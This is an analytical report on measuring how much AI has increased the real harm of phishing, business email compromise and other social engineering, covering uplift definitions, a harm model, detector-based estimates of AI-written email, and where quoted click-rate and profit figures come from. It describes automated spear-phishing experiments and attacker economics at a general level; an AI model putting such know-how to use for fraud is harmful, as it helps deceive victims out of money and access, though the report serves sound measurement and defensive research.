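# Measuring AI's real-world effect on phishing and other social engineering

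## What uplift means and which records could show it

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access, information or money. Its most familiar form is phishing, in which the attacker sends a message that imitates a trusted sender. For example, an employee opens a notice from "the payroll department", follows the link and types a password into a fake login page. In business email compromise (BEC), the attacker poses as a colleague, an executive or a supplier, usually to redirect a payment. An accounts clerk might receive new bank details from what looks like a regular supplier and pay the next invoice to a criminal. Pretexting is slower because the attacker builds trust through an invented scenario before making the harmful request. A man who says he works on the IT help desk might guide a new employee through a "laptop migration" for two days, then ask her to approve a login.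 Voice phishing is phishing by telephone or internet call, with a human or synthetic voice. The caller might claim to work for the bank's fraud team and ask the customer to read out the code that has just arrived by text message.

The labels overlap, and datasets define them differently. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly analysis of security incidents, treats pretexting as separate from phishing. In a passage quoted by TechTarget, it classes an attack as pretexting if somebody on the other end is interacting with the target. By that definition, many voice phishing calls are pretexting.

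Since late 2022, anyone has been able to ask a language model, a system that generates text on request, to write phishing and other social engineering messages. Laboratory studies, which mostly count clicks, show that these messages are persuasive and cheap to produce. Only records of real attacks can show whether attackers do more damage as a result.

### Capability, use and uplift

AI capability means that a model could help an attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers had a model build phishing websites. A basic page took 29 seconds on average, and about 31% of attempts produced a phishing site. The experiment tested what the model could do and involved no criminals or victims.

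AI use means that an attacker turned to a model. Verizon reports that the median attacker "researched or used" AI help in 15 documented attack techniques, and that some did so in as many as 40 or 50. According to TechTarget, these figures came from joint work with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. "Researched or used" covers idle questions as well as live operations, and the count would be the same even if the help had improved none of the attacks.

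Uplift is the difference between what attackers achieve with AI and what the same attackers would have achieved without it. If Y₁ is the result with AI and Y₀ the result without it, uplift is Y₁ − Y₀, or Y₁/Y₀ as a ratio. When an attacker has used AI, Y₀ can't be observed and has to be estimated. The difference can be zero, or negative if the model's advice is bad.

Other writers use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies "uplift" to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means improvement from one model version to the next. AI companies' safety policies often speak of "material uplift" to attackers. One such policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), proposes to measure it by controlled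 trials in which one group has the model and another does not. Such trials estimate a counterfactual, but only for volunteers on a set task. How much criminals gain in the field also depends on what they already know and how their targets defend themselves.

A counterfactual needs a baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives the example of an actor with no access to any AI model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast this "pre-AI" baseline with a "post-AI" one, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The choice matters here because an attacker who moves from last year's model to this year's may gain almost nothing, even if moving from no model to last year's helped a lot. The pre-AI baseline is the relevant one for measuring what AI as a whole has done to social engineering.

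The attacker in the no-AI baseline still has old templates, web search, hired translators and phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of fake login pages and sending software. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) base their framework on this comparison. The framework assesses "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what existing technology already allows. When they applied it to a 2023 analysis of spear phishing (phishing tailored to one person), they found no account of existing defences and no evidence of marginal risk. They add that such gaps do not make a study flawed, since it may have established a capability without making the comparison.

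### From message to loss

For any period, the harm from malicious messages is a product of four factors:

harm = N × d × s × L

N is the number of messages attackers send, d is the share of those that are delivered, s is the share of delivered messages that succeed, and L is the mean loss per success. Because each factor is defined relative to the one before it, their product is exactly the total loss. The success rate s differs from the click rate because a recipient may click and then type nothing, or give up a password that a second login check makes useless.

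Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers send 1,000,000 messages in a year without AI. Filters let 10% through, 0.1% of the delivered messages succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000 on average. That makes 100,000 deliveries, 100 successes and a loss of $500,000. Now suppose that with AI the same attackers send 30% more messages. Filters catch more of them, which lowers the delivered share from 10% to 9%, but better writing raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.12%. The mean loss stays at $5,000. Then 1,300,000 messages yield 117,000 deliveries, about 140 successes and a loss of $702,000. Harm has risen by about 40%, since 1.3 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 1 = 1.404.

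Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide the chain slightly differently. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack. Their "volume uplift" is the ratio of attempts with AI to attempts without it, which is 1.3 in the example. Their "efficacy uplift" is the same ratio for the probability of success, which here combines delivery and persuasion (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Most of the extra harm in the example therefore comes from volume. The writing improved by a fifth, but the filters stopped more messages, so the probability of success rose by only 8%.

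Average rates at each stage of an attack can mislead when the mix of attackers changes. Suppose the original senders still send a million messages, of which 10% are delivered, and still deceive 100 people. Novices using AI add another million crude messages, of which 2% are delivered and 0.05% of those succeed, producing 10 more victims. Across all messages, the share delivered falls from 10% to 6%, and the success rate among delivered messages also falls slightly. An analyst with only those two rates would conclude that attacks had become less effective, even though the number of victims rose from 100 to 110.

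Murray and colleagues ran their own chain on nine kinds of cyberattack. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest proportional increase in harm from the AI systems of late 2025. This modelled estimate is weak because its inputs came from a language model simulating five different security experts, and were tied to benchmarks of hacking skill that do not test social engineering. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They used expert judgement partly because measurements are scarce. Attackers publish little and mostly about their successes, and victims often keep quiet and can report only the attacks they noticed.

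### Which record covers which part

Each of the existing records covers part of the chain. The table shows what an analyst would find in each record if the first example were real, all its victims were organisations and every success led to a confirmed data theft.

| Record | Part of the chain | Change in the example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filters | Attempts (N) and the blocked share | Blocked messages up 31% | What recipients did; messages that slipped through unnoticed |
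| Breach datasets | Successes against organisations | Breaches up 40% | Failed attempts; individuals; frauds that expose no data |
| Victims' complaints | Reported successes and losses | Reported losses up 40%, if victims report as often as before | Victims who stay silent; all failed attempts |
| AI companies' accounts of banned users | Preparation, before anything is sent | No direct figure for N, d, s or L | Usually the result |

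Filter telemetry, the data that an email-security product records automatically as it sorts messages, comes closest to N. It is also the only one of these records that contains many failures, and nobody can calculate a success rate without them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that existing filters work against spear phishing whether a person or a model wrote it, so better prose does not necessarily raise d.

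Breach datasets record attacks that succeeded. Verizon's 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025, drawn from almost a hundred contributors. Phishing was the way in for 16% of them and pretexting for 6%. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorised party. If a clerk pays a false invoice but discloses no data, the company loses money without a breach, so breach counts can miss much of BEC. They also can't show whether a 40% rise in breaches came from more messages, better delivery or better persuasion.

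Complaints are the main source for L, which varies widely by type of fraud. Jackson and colleagues cite the FBI's 2024 count of 193,407 phishing and spoofing complaints, with a little over $70 million in losses, or roughly $360 each. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses from BEC for 2025. If attackers moved from mass phishing to BEC, N could fall while harm rose. Complaint totals also depend on how willing victims are to report. In the example, if victims reported 15% of losses before AI and 11% after, the reported total would go from $75,000 to about $77,000, and a 40% rise in harm would look like 3%.

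The FBI now counts AI-related complaints separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that the bureau received 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. The count covers complaints that referenced AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the bureau thinks the true figures may be higher. Even a perfect count would measure AI use rather than uplift, because it would include money that some victims would have lost to a fraudster without AI.

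AI companies can see the start of an attack, such as a request for a convincing invoice email, but they seldom learn whether the user sent the email or whether anybody paid. They also cannot see attackers who run openly released models on their own machines, because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, the developers of such models do not by default observe how people use them.

### Savings that leave harm unchanged

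Uplift can be real without appearing in any record of harm. Suppose a fraudster spends forty hours a month writing messages, and using a model cuts that to ten. If he sends the same number of messages to the same people with the same effect, N, d, s and L don't change. He saves thirty hours a month, and his victims lose as much as before. Claims of uplift therefore need to specify what was affected, since the model in this example reduces labour without increasing losses.

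Cheaper labour increases harm only if it changes one of the four factors. An attacker can use the time saved to send more messages or research each target more closely. He can also target people who were previously not worth the effort. A message is profitable when its expected return, d × s × L, exceeds its cost. (This assumes the attacker receives everything the victim loses, which overstates his return.) If a tailored email to a small firm brings in $20 on average and takes $30 of work, a rational attacker leaves the firm alone. If a model cuts the work to $10, the firm becomes worth attacking. Larger firms that were already worth attacking may see no difference.

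None of this follows if writing was never the bottleneck. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied nearly 98,000 AI-related discussions on cybercrime forums. They identify "boring" logistical work as a key barrier to growth in many criminal businesses: administration, managing customers, and cashing out (turning the proceeds into spendable money). In forum posts from the first half of 2026, they found that the gain from AI coding tools looked like "a new baseline rather than a gold rush", with some users taking low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income from fraud. This is decent evidence that widespread use can bring only modest returns, but it applies to phishing only indirectly because it concerns programming. They also say that the forums offer little direct insight into fraud against companies, which seems to be the work of more professional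 groups.

AI can be used in a successful fraud without increasing losses. Suppose a fraudster who writes fluent English uses a model to write an email impersonating a company's supplier, and the company pays him $40,000. The model cuts his writing time from fifteen minutes to five. The case shows both capability and use. A perfect detector would label the message as AI-written, and a well-informed victim could truthfully tell the FBI that AI was involved. But the uplift in losses is zero if he would otherwise have sent an equally good email and does nothing harmful with the ten minutes he saves.

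Suppose instead that he uses the saved time to make more attempts. If finding the target, studying its suppliers, writing the email and handling the replies take three hours in all, saving ten minutes per attempt lets him make about 6% more attempts (180/170). Hughes and colleagues found a similar effect among programmers on the forums, where AI assistants mainly saved time for people who already had some skill, but they caution that people judge their own productivity gains very badly.

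A fraudster who cannot write English and has no translator might use the same model to produce the same email, word for word, and take the same $40,000. The filter, the company and the FBI would record the two frauds identically. But without the model, this fraudster would have sent no email, or one the clerk would have dismissed, so the uplift is most or all of the $40,000.

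## How researchers estimate the share of malicious email written by AI

Nothing in an email proves who or what composed it. The headers record which servers handled the message and when, and a filter can inspect the links and attachments, but text pasted from a chatbot has the same characters as text typed by hand. Sophos, a security company, writes in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that AI assistance is invisible in the telemetry of many incidents. It describes one unusual case in which its staff could examine a device that still held the attackers' development framework. Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can directly show.

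One method is to compare real attacks with text known to be written by AI. For *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, researchers had the services produce phishing emails and web pages, then looked for similar ones in real attacks. They could not attribute any real email or page to the services. On cosine similarity, where identical texts score 1, the closest pair of emails scored 0.64 and the closest pair of web pages 0.84. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, since a model given the same request twice will usually word its answer differently.

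Attackers occasionally forget to delete a phrase that shows a chatbot wrote the email. *The email Turing Test* (2024), by Barracuda, a company that sells email filters, gives the example "as of my last knowledge update". Counting such phrases would miss AI-written emails from more careful attackers.

Researchers therefore estimate the AI-authorship share of a defined set of messages rather than trying to prove who wrote any one email. This share is the fraction of messages whose text a language model wrote or rewrote. Researchers run a detector, a program that scores text for signs of machine writing, over a large collection of mail. The detector will miss some AI text and flag some human text, so they also need to know how often it makes each mistake.

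Researchers can estimate a detector's false-positive rate (the fraction of human-written messages that it wrongly labels as AI-written) by running it on email sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hardly anyone wrote email with a language model before then, so researchers can treat those messages as human-written. If a detector flags 4% of the emails from mid-2022, its false-positive rate is about 4%. A few writing tools built on earlier models were already on sale, so some of the older email may contain AI text. That would make the false-positive rate look too high and estimates for later years come out slightly too low.

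Old malicious emails that passed through the same filter are also a much closer match for the emails being studied than news articles or essays are. This matters because an error rate measured on one collection of text can be badly wrong for another. *DACTYL* (2025) compares two detectors trained with different objectives. The conventional one did marginally better on a test set of student essays. In a simulated deployment on other student essays, however, its best false-positive rate was 91%, while it caught 86% of the AI-written essays, so it was more likely to flag a person's essay than a model's. The other detector wrongly flagged under 1% of the human-written essays. A vendor's error rate from news articles or essays is therefore a poor guide to its detector's error rate on fake invoices.

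### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Let p be the AI-authorship share, t the share of AI-written messages that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate. AI-written messages make up p of the collection, and the detector flags t of them. Human-written messages make up 1 − p, and the detector flags f of them. The share of all messages that it flags, q, is therefore

q = pt + (1 − p)f

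Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = p(t − f), and so

p = (q − f)/(t − f)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 84% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 4% of human-written ones. An analyst runs it on 10,000 BEC emails and it flags 1,200, so q is 12%. The corrected share is (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.84 − 0.04) = 10%, or 1,000 emails. The detector catches 840 of those and wrongly flags 360 of the other 9,000, which adds up to the 1,200 flags. This means 30% of the flags are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 4%.

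An error in f, the false-positive rate measured on the pre-ChatGPT baseline emails, affects the estimate most when the share of AI-written email is small. If the true rate were 8%, the estimate in this example would fall from 10% to about 5%. If the detector had flagged half of the emails, the same change in f would lower the estimate only from 57.5% to about 55%.

Researchers have no equally good way to measure t. Nobody has a large collection of attackers' emails known to be AI-written, so researchers generate their own and count how many the detector catches. Attackers may use other models or instructions, so the detector may catch a different share of their emails. A cautious analyst can avoid this problem by assuming that the detector misses nothing, which means setting t to 1. In the example, that gives (0.12 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04), or about 8.3%. As long as f is right, the true share can't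 be lower than that, because any AI-written emails the detector missed would add to it.

### The Columbia, Chicago and Barracuda study

The main measurement of this kind comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, ACM Internet Measurement Conference, 2025). The team, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, examined hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. The emails covered about ten months before ChatGPT's release and 29 months after it.

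The researchers ran three detection methods on the emails and calibrated each one. They used the pre-ChatGPT emails to measure how often a method wrongly flagged human writing, and a varied set of emails they had generated with language models to measure how much AI text it caught. All three methods indicated that attackers had steadily increased their use of language models since ChatGPT's release. This agreement makes it less likely that the trend comes from a flaw in one detector, although different detectors can share flaws.

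Hao and colleagues based their headline figures on their most precise method, the one whose flags were most often right. They estimated that by April 2025 language models had generated at least about 51% of the spam and at least about 14% of the BEC emails in the dataset. The true shares could be well above these figures, because a detector that flags only the clearest cases rarely mistakes human writing for AI text but misses more of the AI text.

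Accounts of the study often omit that qualification. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* gives 51% as the share written by AI "rather than a human", which implies that people wrote the other 49%, but the study doesn't show that. The company also applies the result to the average junk folder, although the emails were collected from its own customers and most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken.

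Barracuda attributes the lower share for BEC to the precision these attacks need, since they typically target one senior person with a request for money. Part of the gap could also come from the detectors. Barracuda noted in 2024 that emails are often too short for a detector to analyze well, and a BEC attack may open with a line as brief as "Are you at your desk?". But length would explain the whole gap only if the detector caught AI-written BEC about a quarter as often as AI-written spam (14/51 ≈ 0.27), so slower adoption probably accounts for some of it.

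The researchers also compared the emails they had classed as AI-written with the rest. The AI-written ones were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language. They did not convey significantly more or less urgency, the pressure to act at once that fraudsters have long relied on. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, quotes Hao's summary that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

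The finding about formality is partly circular. Barracuda described AI-generated text in 2024 as often verbose and overly formal, and a detector that has learned this pattern will tend to label formal emails as AI-written. It is more likely to mislabel a clumsy AI-written email as human, or an email written by a fluent fraudster as AI. Some difference in style would then appear even if attackers' use of AI had changed nothing. The result on urgency is more informative because urgency isn't an obvious mark of machine writing.

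Hao and colleagues also found groups of spam emails that seemed to be reworded versions of one message. Barracuda suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks. That is possible, but the texts alone can't establish it, because a spammer might reword each copy only so that a filter that has blocked one won't recognise the next. To show that attackers were running tests, researchers would need to see them drop the less successful versions and send more of the more successful ones.

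### The doubling in Verizon's figures

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* brought a second measurement to a wide audience. Its summary cites data from an unnamed partner showing that "synthetically generated text in malicious emails has doubled over the past two years". CIO Dive gave the period as one year. DomainTools, which contributed to Verizon's report, cites the report for a rise from around 5% to 10%, and Dashlane's *GenAI to Accelerate Internal and External Risks for Businesses* dates those levels to 2022 and 2025.

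The partner was probably Mimecast, another email-security company, though this is an inference. Williams writes in *Verizon: 60% of breaches involve human error*, on Mimecast's website, that the company contributed intelligence on AI-generated phishing to the 2025 edition. Mimecast had also built a detector that could produce such a figure. Lee describes in *How ChatGPT Upended Email* how Mimecast's data scientists trained a model on more than 20,000 emails, drawn from the company's data and from text by five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested it on four other collections, including a set of fraud emails that predated language models.

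They then sampled 1,000 emails a month from January 2022 to June 2024. The detector labelled 2,330 of the 30,000 as AI-written, or 7.8%, and the proportion rose after ChatGPT's release. Lee states that the aim was to estimate how widespread AI writing was, not to find malicious messages, so the 7.8% describes email in general. If Verizon's partner drew its numbers from a similar sample, the phrase "malicious emails" would be wrong, but Mimecast may equally have run the detector only on malicious email for Verizon.

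The 5% starting point is a bigger problem. If it describes 2022, eleven of the twelve months came before ChatGPT, and most of the flagged emails were probably false positives. Suppose the false-positive rate f is 5% and the detector catches 90% of AI text. If it flags 10% of emails in 2025, the corrected share is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 6%, up from almost nothing. Saying that AI text doubled to 10% would then understate its growth and overstate its share in 2025. If the 5% dates from early 2023 instead, as Verizon's "past two years" suggests, more of those flagged emails could be AI-written. Verizon's figures support the claim that AI text increased, but not a precise rate of growth.

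Lee's examples also show that the text of a single message is weak evidence of whether AI wrote it. For one BEC email, the only listed sign of AI writing is the greeting "Hello!". For another, the signs are "I hope this message finds you well" and the repetition of "gift cards" and "surprise". People wrote all of these things long before 2022. The detector weighs many features at once and may be more accurate than these lists suggest, but an analyst who relied on the listed signs would mistake many human-written emails for AI-written ones.

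### Later figures

Measurements from 2026 are harder to interpret. Decarne writes in *Findings from the 2026 Verizon DBIR that should shape your defenses*, another Mimecast article, that Verizon's 2026 edition again reports a doubling of AI-assisted text in malicious email, this time based on data from Anthropic. That attribution is doubtful, because Anthropic describes the analysis behind its contribution as a study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic sorted the accounts' activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Data from banned accounts can show what those users asked for, but it can't be used to estimate what fraction of the world's malicious email is AI-written, because it contains no email from anyone else.

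SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* reports that AI-generated phishing made up 1% to 4% of detected attacks until late 2025, then "surged by a factor of 14" in December to account for 56% of the threats that got past email filters. Although 56% is 14 times 4%, SecureWorld's wording applies the two percentages to different sets of messages, detected attacks and attacks that filters missed. The 1% to 4% range is also far below the minimum of 14% that Hao and colleagues estimated for BEC in April 2025. The two counts probably define or detect AI text differently, so the December figure can't extend the earlier trend. Some vendors' claims are higher still, such as the 83% in ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*.

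| Source | Messages counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam that Barracuda detected | April 2025 | At least about 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | BEC that Barracuda detected | April 2025 | At least about 14% |
| Lee | General sample of Mimecast's email | January 2022 to June 2024 | 7.8% |
| Verizon | Malicious email from an unnamed partner | Two years to early 2025 | Doubled, from about 5% to about 10% |
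| SecureWorld | Detected attacks | Until late 2025 | 1% to 4% |
| SecureWorld | Threats that passed filters | December 2025 | 56% |

### Which messages enter the count

The 51% figure applies to spam, meaning unsolicited bulk email, much of which advertises a product or service and doesn't try to steal a password. Greenberg, in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, nevertheless applies it to "all malicious and spam emails". Combining the categories would also hide the lower AI share in BEC, the category that matters more. If a filter caught a million spam emails and 10,000 BEC emails, with AI shares of 51% and 14%, the combined share would be 50.6%, almost the same as for spam alone. The study gives no separate estimate for the familiar phishing email with a link to a fake login page.

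Barracuda's dataset also contains only mail that Barracuda detected. Suppose attackers send 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written messages, and a filter catches 90% of the AI-written ones and 95% of the human-written ones. The filter's records will contain 900 AI-written messages out of 1,850, or about 49%, close to the true 50%. But 100 of the 150 messages that reach people will be AI-written, or 67%. If polished writing helps messages get past filters, as Barracuda thinks likely, the study understates AI's share of the mail that recipients see. The study could also overstate that share, because Barracuda was working in 2024 on using signs of AI writing to help catch spam and phishing, and a filter that did so would put extra AI text into its own records. A change from counting detected attacks to counting missed ones could also explain part of the jump that SecureWorld reports, since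 it can raise the percentage even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

The share of messages written by AI can also differ from the share of attackers who use it. Suppose 99 spammers each write one email and send it to 100 people, while one spammer uses a model and sends 10,100 emails. AI then accounts for just over half of the messages, but only 1% of the spammers use it. Analysts often remove duplicates to stop big campaigns from dominating, but here that could move the estimate even further from the share of attackers. The 99 human-written emails would shrink to one copy each. If the model had reworded its email into 1,000 versions, all of them would remain, and AI's share would rise to 91% (1,000 out of 1,099). This is a practical concern because Hao and colleagues found reworded spam. It probably affects BEC less, because BEC attackers send fewer and more targeted messages.

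The share of malicious email written by AI can rise without attackers sending more. Suppose they send a thousand emails a day, all written by people. The AI-written share would reach 51% if 510 of them were written by AI instead, or if all thousand continued and other senders added 1,041 AI-written emails. The total would roughly double only in the second case.

### Ageing detectors and polished text

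The correction formula treats t and f as fixed, but both can change. New models write differently from the ones used to train and test detectors, so t, the share of AI text that a detector catches, may fall. Mimecast trained its detector on text from models released by 2024, all of which have since had successors. Attackers can also lower t by paraphrasing their text with a tool.

The detector in the first example has t at 84% and f at 4%. If the true share of AI-written BEC rises from 10% to 15% over two years while t falls to 60%, the share of emails flagged rises only from 12% to 12.4%. An analyst who still uses the old value of t will estimate the AI-written share at 10.5% and conclude that it has barely changed, when it has grown by half.

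The false-positive rate can also drift. People may pick up phrases from the AI text they read, and fraudsters move on to new stories with new vocabulary. If f doubles to 8% while the true share stays at 10%, the detector will flag 15.6% of emails. The old correction will then give an estimate of 14.5%, so attackers' use of AI will seem to have grown by almost half.

Researchers can update t, the share of AI-written emails a detector catches, by generating test emails with each new model. They can't update f, the share of human-written emails it wrongly flags, in the same way, because no email written after November 2022 is certain to be human-written. The baseline of 2022 mail therefore becomes less reliable each year. This matters less for the April 2025 spam estimate of 51%, because no plausible rise in false positives could produce a share that large. The 14% estimate for business email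 compromise (BEC) is more sensitive to such a rise. If a detector had come to flag an extra 4% of human-written emails, that alone could account for more than a quarter of the estimate.

Even a perfect detector wouldn't show how much the AI contributed to an email. One attacker might ask a model for a complete email from a fake supplier, another might write the email himself and ask the model to correct his English, and a third might use it to translate a message that worked in another language. All three emails belong in the AI-authorship share, and a detector may flag them all, but the model supplied the idea for at most one. Hao and colleagues found evidence that attackers use language models to polish their emails, which fits their finding that the level of urgency didn't change. Their figures don't show that AI runs 51% of spam campaigns, because running a campaign also involves choosing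 the targets, the story and the fake website.

Polishing also makes t harder to define. A detector might catch nearly all the emails that a model wrote from scratch but few of those that a model only lightly corrected. Researchers who test only on fully generated emails will then overestimate t and underestimate how many attackers use AI.

### AI text in legitimate writing

Honest senders, as well as attackers, started using chatbots after 2022. Barracuda pointed out in 2024 that language models help honest senders too, especially those who aren't writing in their first language, and that many plugins already summarised, composed and corrected people's email. In Mimecast's general sample, the detector also found more AI writing after ChatGPT's release, but Lee couldn't say whether this came from people writing in a second language or from people who wanted better emails.

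Scientific writing changed over the same years. Lee cites an analysis of 14 million papers from 2010 to 2024, in which certain "style words" became much more common after late 2022. "Delves" appeared 25 times more often in 2024 than before. Like the email studies, the analysis treats text from before ChatGPT as the human norm and looks for departures from it. Since scientists and spammers had little in common except access to the same new tools, the changes in both kinds of writing suggest that those tools played a part.

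The share of malicious email written by AI therefore needs to be compared with the share of ordinary email written by AI. If 51% of spam is AI-written and so is 45% of legitimate marketing (a made-up figure), spammers have adopted AI only slightly faster than other bulk senders. If the marketing figure is instead 10%, they have adopted it much faster. The comparison also determines whether AI authorship can help a filter detect spam, as Barracuda hoped. Learning that a message was AI-written would multiply the odds that it was spam by about five if the marketing figure were 10%, but would hardly change them if it were 45%.

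Mimecast's 7.8% can't serve as a baseline for Barracuda's figures because it is an average over 30 months, eleven of them before ChatGPT, and comes from a different detector and different customers. A fair test would run one detector on legitimate and malicious emails from the same months, in the same languages and of similar length. It would also compare spam with marketing emails, and BEC with ordinary messages about invoices and payments. If 25% of real suppliers' emails were AI-written, a 14% share for BEC would mean that fraudsters were using AI less than the companies they impersonate.

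## Where the most quoted figures come from

According to many accounts of AI phishing, 54% of people click on the link in an AI-written email, compared with 12% for an ordinary one. These figures come from an experiment on 101 volunteers recruited around university campuses, not from measurements of criminals' emails.

### The experiment behind 54% and 12%

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their university and field of work, and the researchers used a spreadsheet to assign each person at random to one of four groups. The researchers told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, and revealed only afterwards that the emails were phishing tests.

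The control group received an email adapted from spam in the researchers' own inboxes. Email programs blocked the originals, so the researchers made the message less suspicious until every program they tried let it through. Human experts wrote a single invitation to apply for research assistant posts and sent it to everyone in the second group. For the third group, an automated tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an individual email about that person's work. The same tool wrote the fourth group's emails, but a person could correct them before they were sent.

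| Email | Tailoring | Click rate | Implied clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | Slight | 12% | 3 of 26 |
| Human experts | One email suited to the whole group | 54% | 13 of 24 |
| AI, fully automated | Individual | 54% | 14 of 26 |
| AI with human help | Individual | 56% | 14 of 25 |

(The last column is an inference from the more exact percentages in the paper's economic analysis and the total of 101.)

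The 4.5-fold gap is therefore between tailored and generic email. Human experts beat the spam by the same margin without AI, so the AI emails had about the same click rate as those written by a skilled person.

Even that result is imprecise because the groups were so small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the automated emails and the experts' email runs from about 28 percentage points worse to 28 points better. The ratio of 4.5 depends on three clicks in the control group, and its interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 14. We can be fairly confident that the tailored emails did better than the spam, but not that they did 4.5 times better.

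The setting affected the rates too. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails based on their backgrounds, so a message about their own research may have seemed less odd to them than to someone who hadn't signed up. They had also told the researchers where they worked and what they worked on, which helped the tool find the right person, though it still profiled the wrong one in 4% of cases. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their gift card within a week. Some of the rest may never have opened the email, in which case the click rate among people who read it was higher.

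An earlier experiment on 112 people, with the same lead author, had a different result. Up to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, while up to 79% clicked on emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. Heiding and colleagues see their newer result as evidence that models have caught up with experts. That may well be right, but two small experiments with different emails can't establish how fast the models caught up.

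### "Up to 50 times" more profitable

The experiment gives better evidence about labour. When the researchers did the tool's work by hand for four targets, they needed about 23 minutes to research each person and 10 to write each email. The tool did both for around four cents. Checking and correcting its work took less than three minutes per message, and most corrections changed only one or a few words.

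From such savings Heiding and colleagues derived a second popular figure, that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They calculate the expected revenue from one email as

revenue = m × p × q

where m is the money from one successful fraud, p is the click rate and q is the chance that a click leads to any money. They measured only p. For m they took an industry estimate of $136. They found no credible estimate of q, so they borrowed the rates at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers: 0.6% in the worst industry, 2.35% at the median and 7.9% in the best, food and beverages.

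With the highest of these rates, an automated email brings in 0.538 × $136 × 0.079, or $5.78, and the experts' email brings in $5.82. But in the model, an automated email takes one minute and an expert's takes thirty. After small fixed costs and the attacker's time, valued at an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, the automated attacker makes about $339 an hour and the expert about $6, a ratio of 55. At the median rate the expert loses money, so there is no meaningful ratio.

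The model also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so Heiding and colleagues warn that it probably overstates profits. As an invented example, if each successful fraud took two more hours of work, such as logging in to the victim's account and moving the money, the automated attacker's profit would fall to about $51 an hour and the expert's to about $4.50. The ratio between them would drop from 55 to 11. Hughes and colleagues found that this kind of logistical work held back criminal businesses on the forums they studied.

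The 50-fold figure also excludes the cost of building the tool, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120. To recover that cost, an attacker would have to target about 2,900 people at the highest value of q, 10,200 at the median and 54,100 at the lowest. A gang that sends millions of emails could reach any of these totals, but someone who defrauds a few firms a month could not.

### From 101 volunteers to "we are seeing"

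Microsoft (2025) included the comparison in its yearly *Digital Defense Report*, on a page about how phishing had changed over the previous year. It wrote that AI-automated emails had a 54% click rate, compared with "12% for standard attempts". The report doesn't mention an experiment, the 101 volunteers or the human experts who also reached 54%.

The reference list includes the source of the click rates, a preprint by Heiding and colleagues. But the note that leads to it comes two sentences after the rates, following the claim about 50-fold profits, and the list entry describes only that claim. A reader could easily mistake the click rates for Microsoft's own telemetry, since the report opens by explaining that the company screens five billion emails a day. Microsoft's summary of the report makes this mistake even easier by showing the 54% figure next to a statistic on 15.9 billion attempts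 to create accounts, which the company did monitor.

By April 2026, Microsoft was presenting the result as an observation of real attacks. Its *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) states that when attackers build AI into phishing, "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%", compared with roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns. The post gives no source for these figures, and its only footnote supports a point about geography. Microsoft could in principle have measured click-through rates in the field, but it would first have had to work out which emails AI had written, and the results would have been very unlikely to match both of the experiment's percentages. The figures almost certainly come from the same experiment on 101 people.

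The post also calls the difference between click rates of 12% and 54% a "450% increase". The higher rate is 4.5 times the lower one, which makes the increase 350%, the figure in Heiding and colleagues' abstract.

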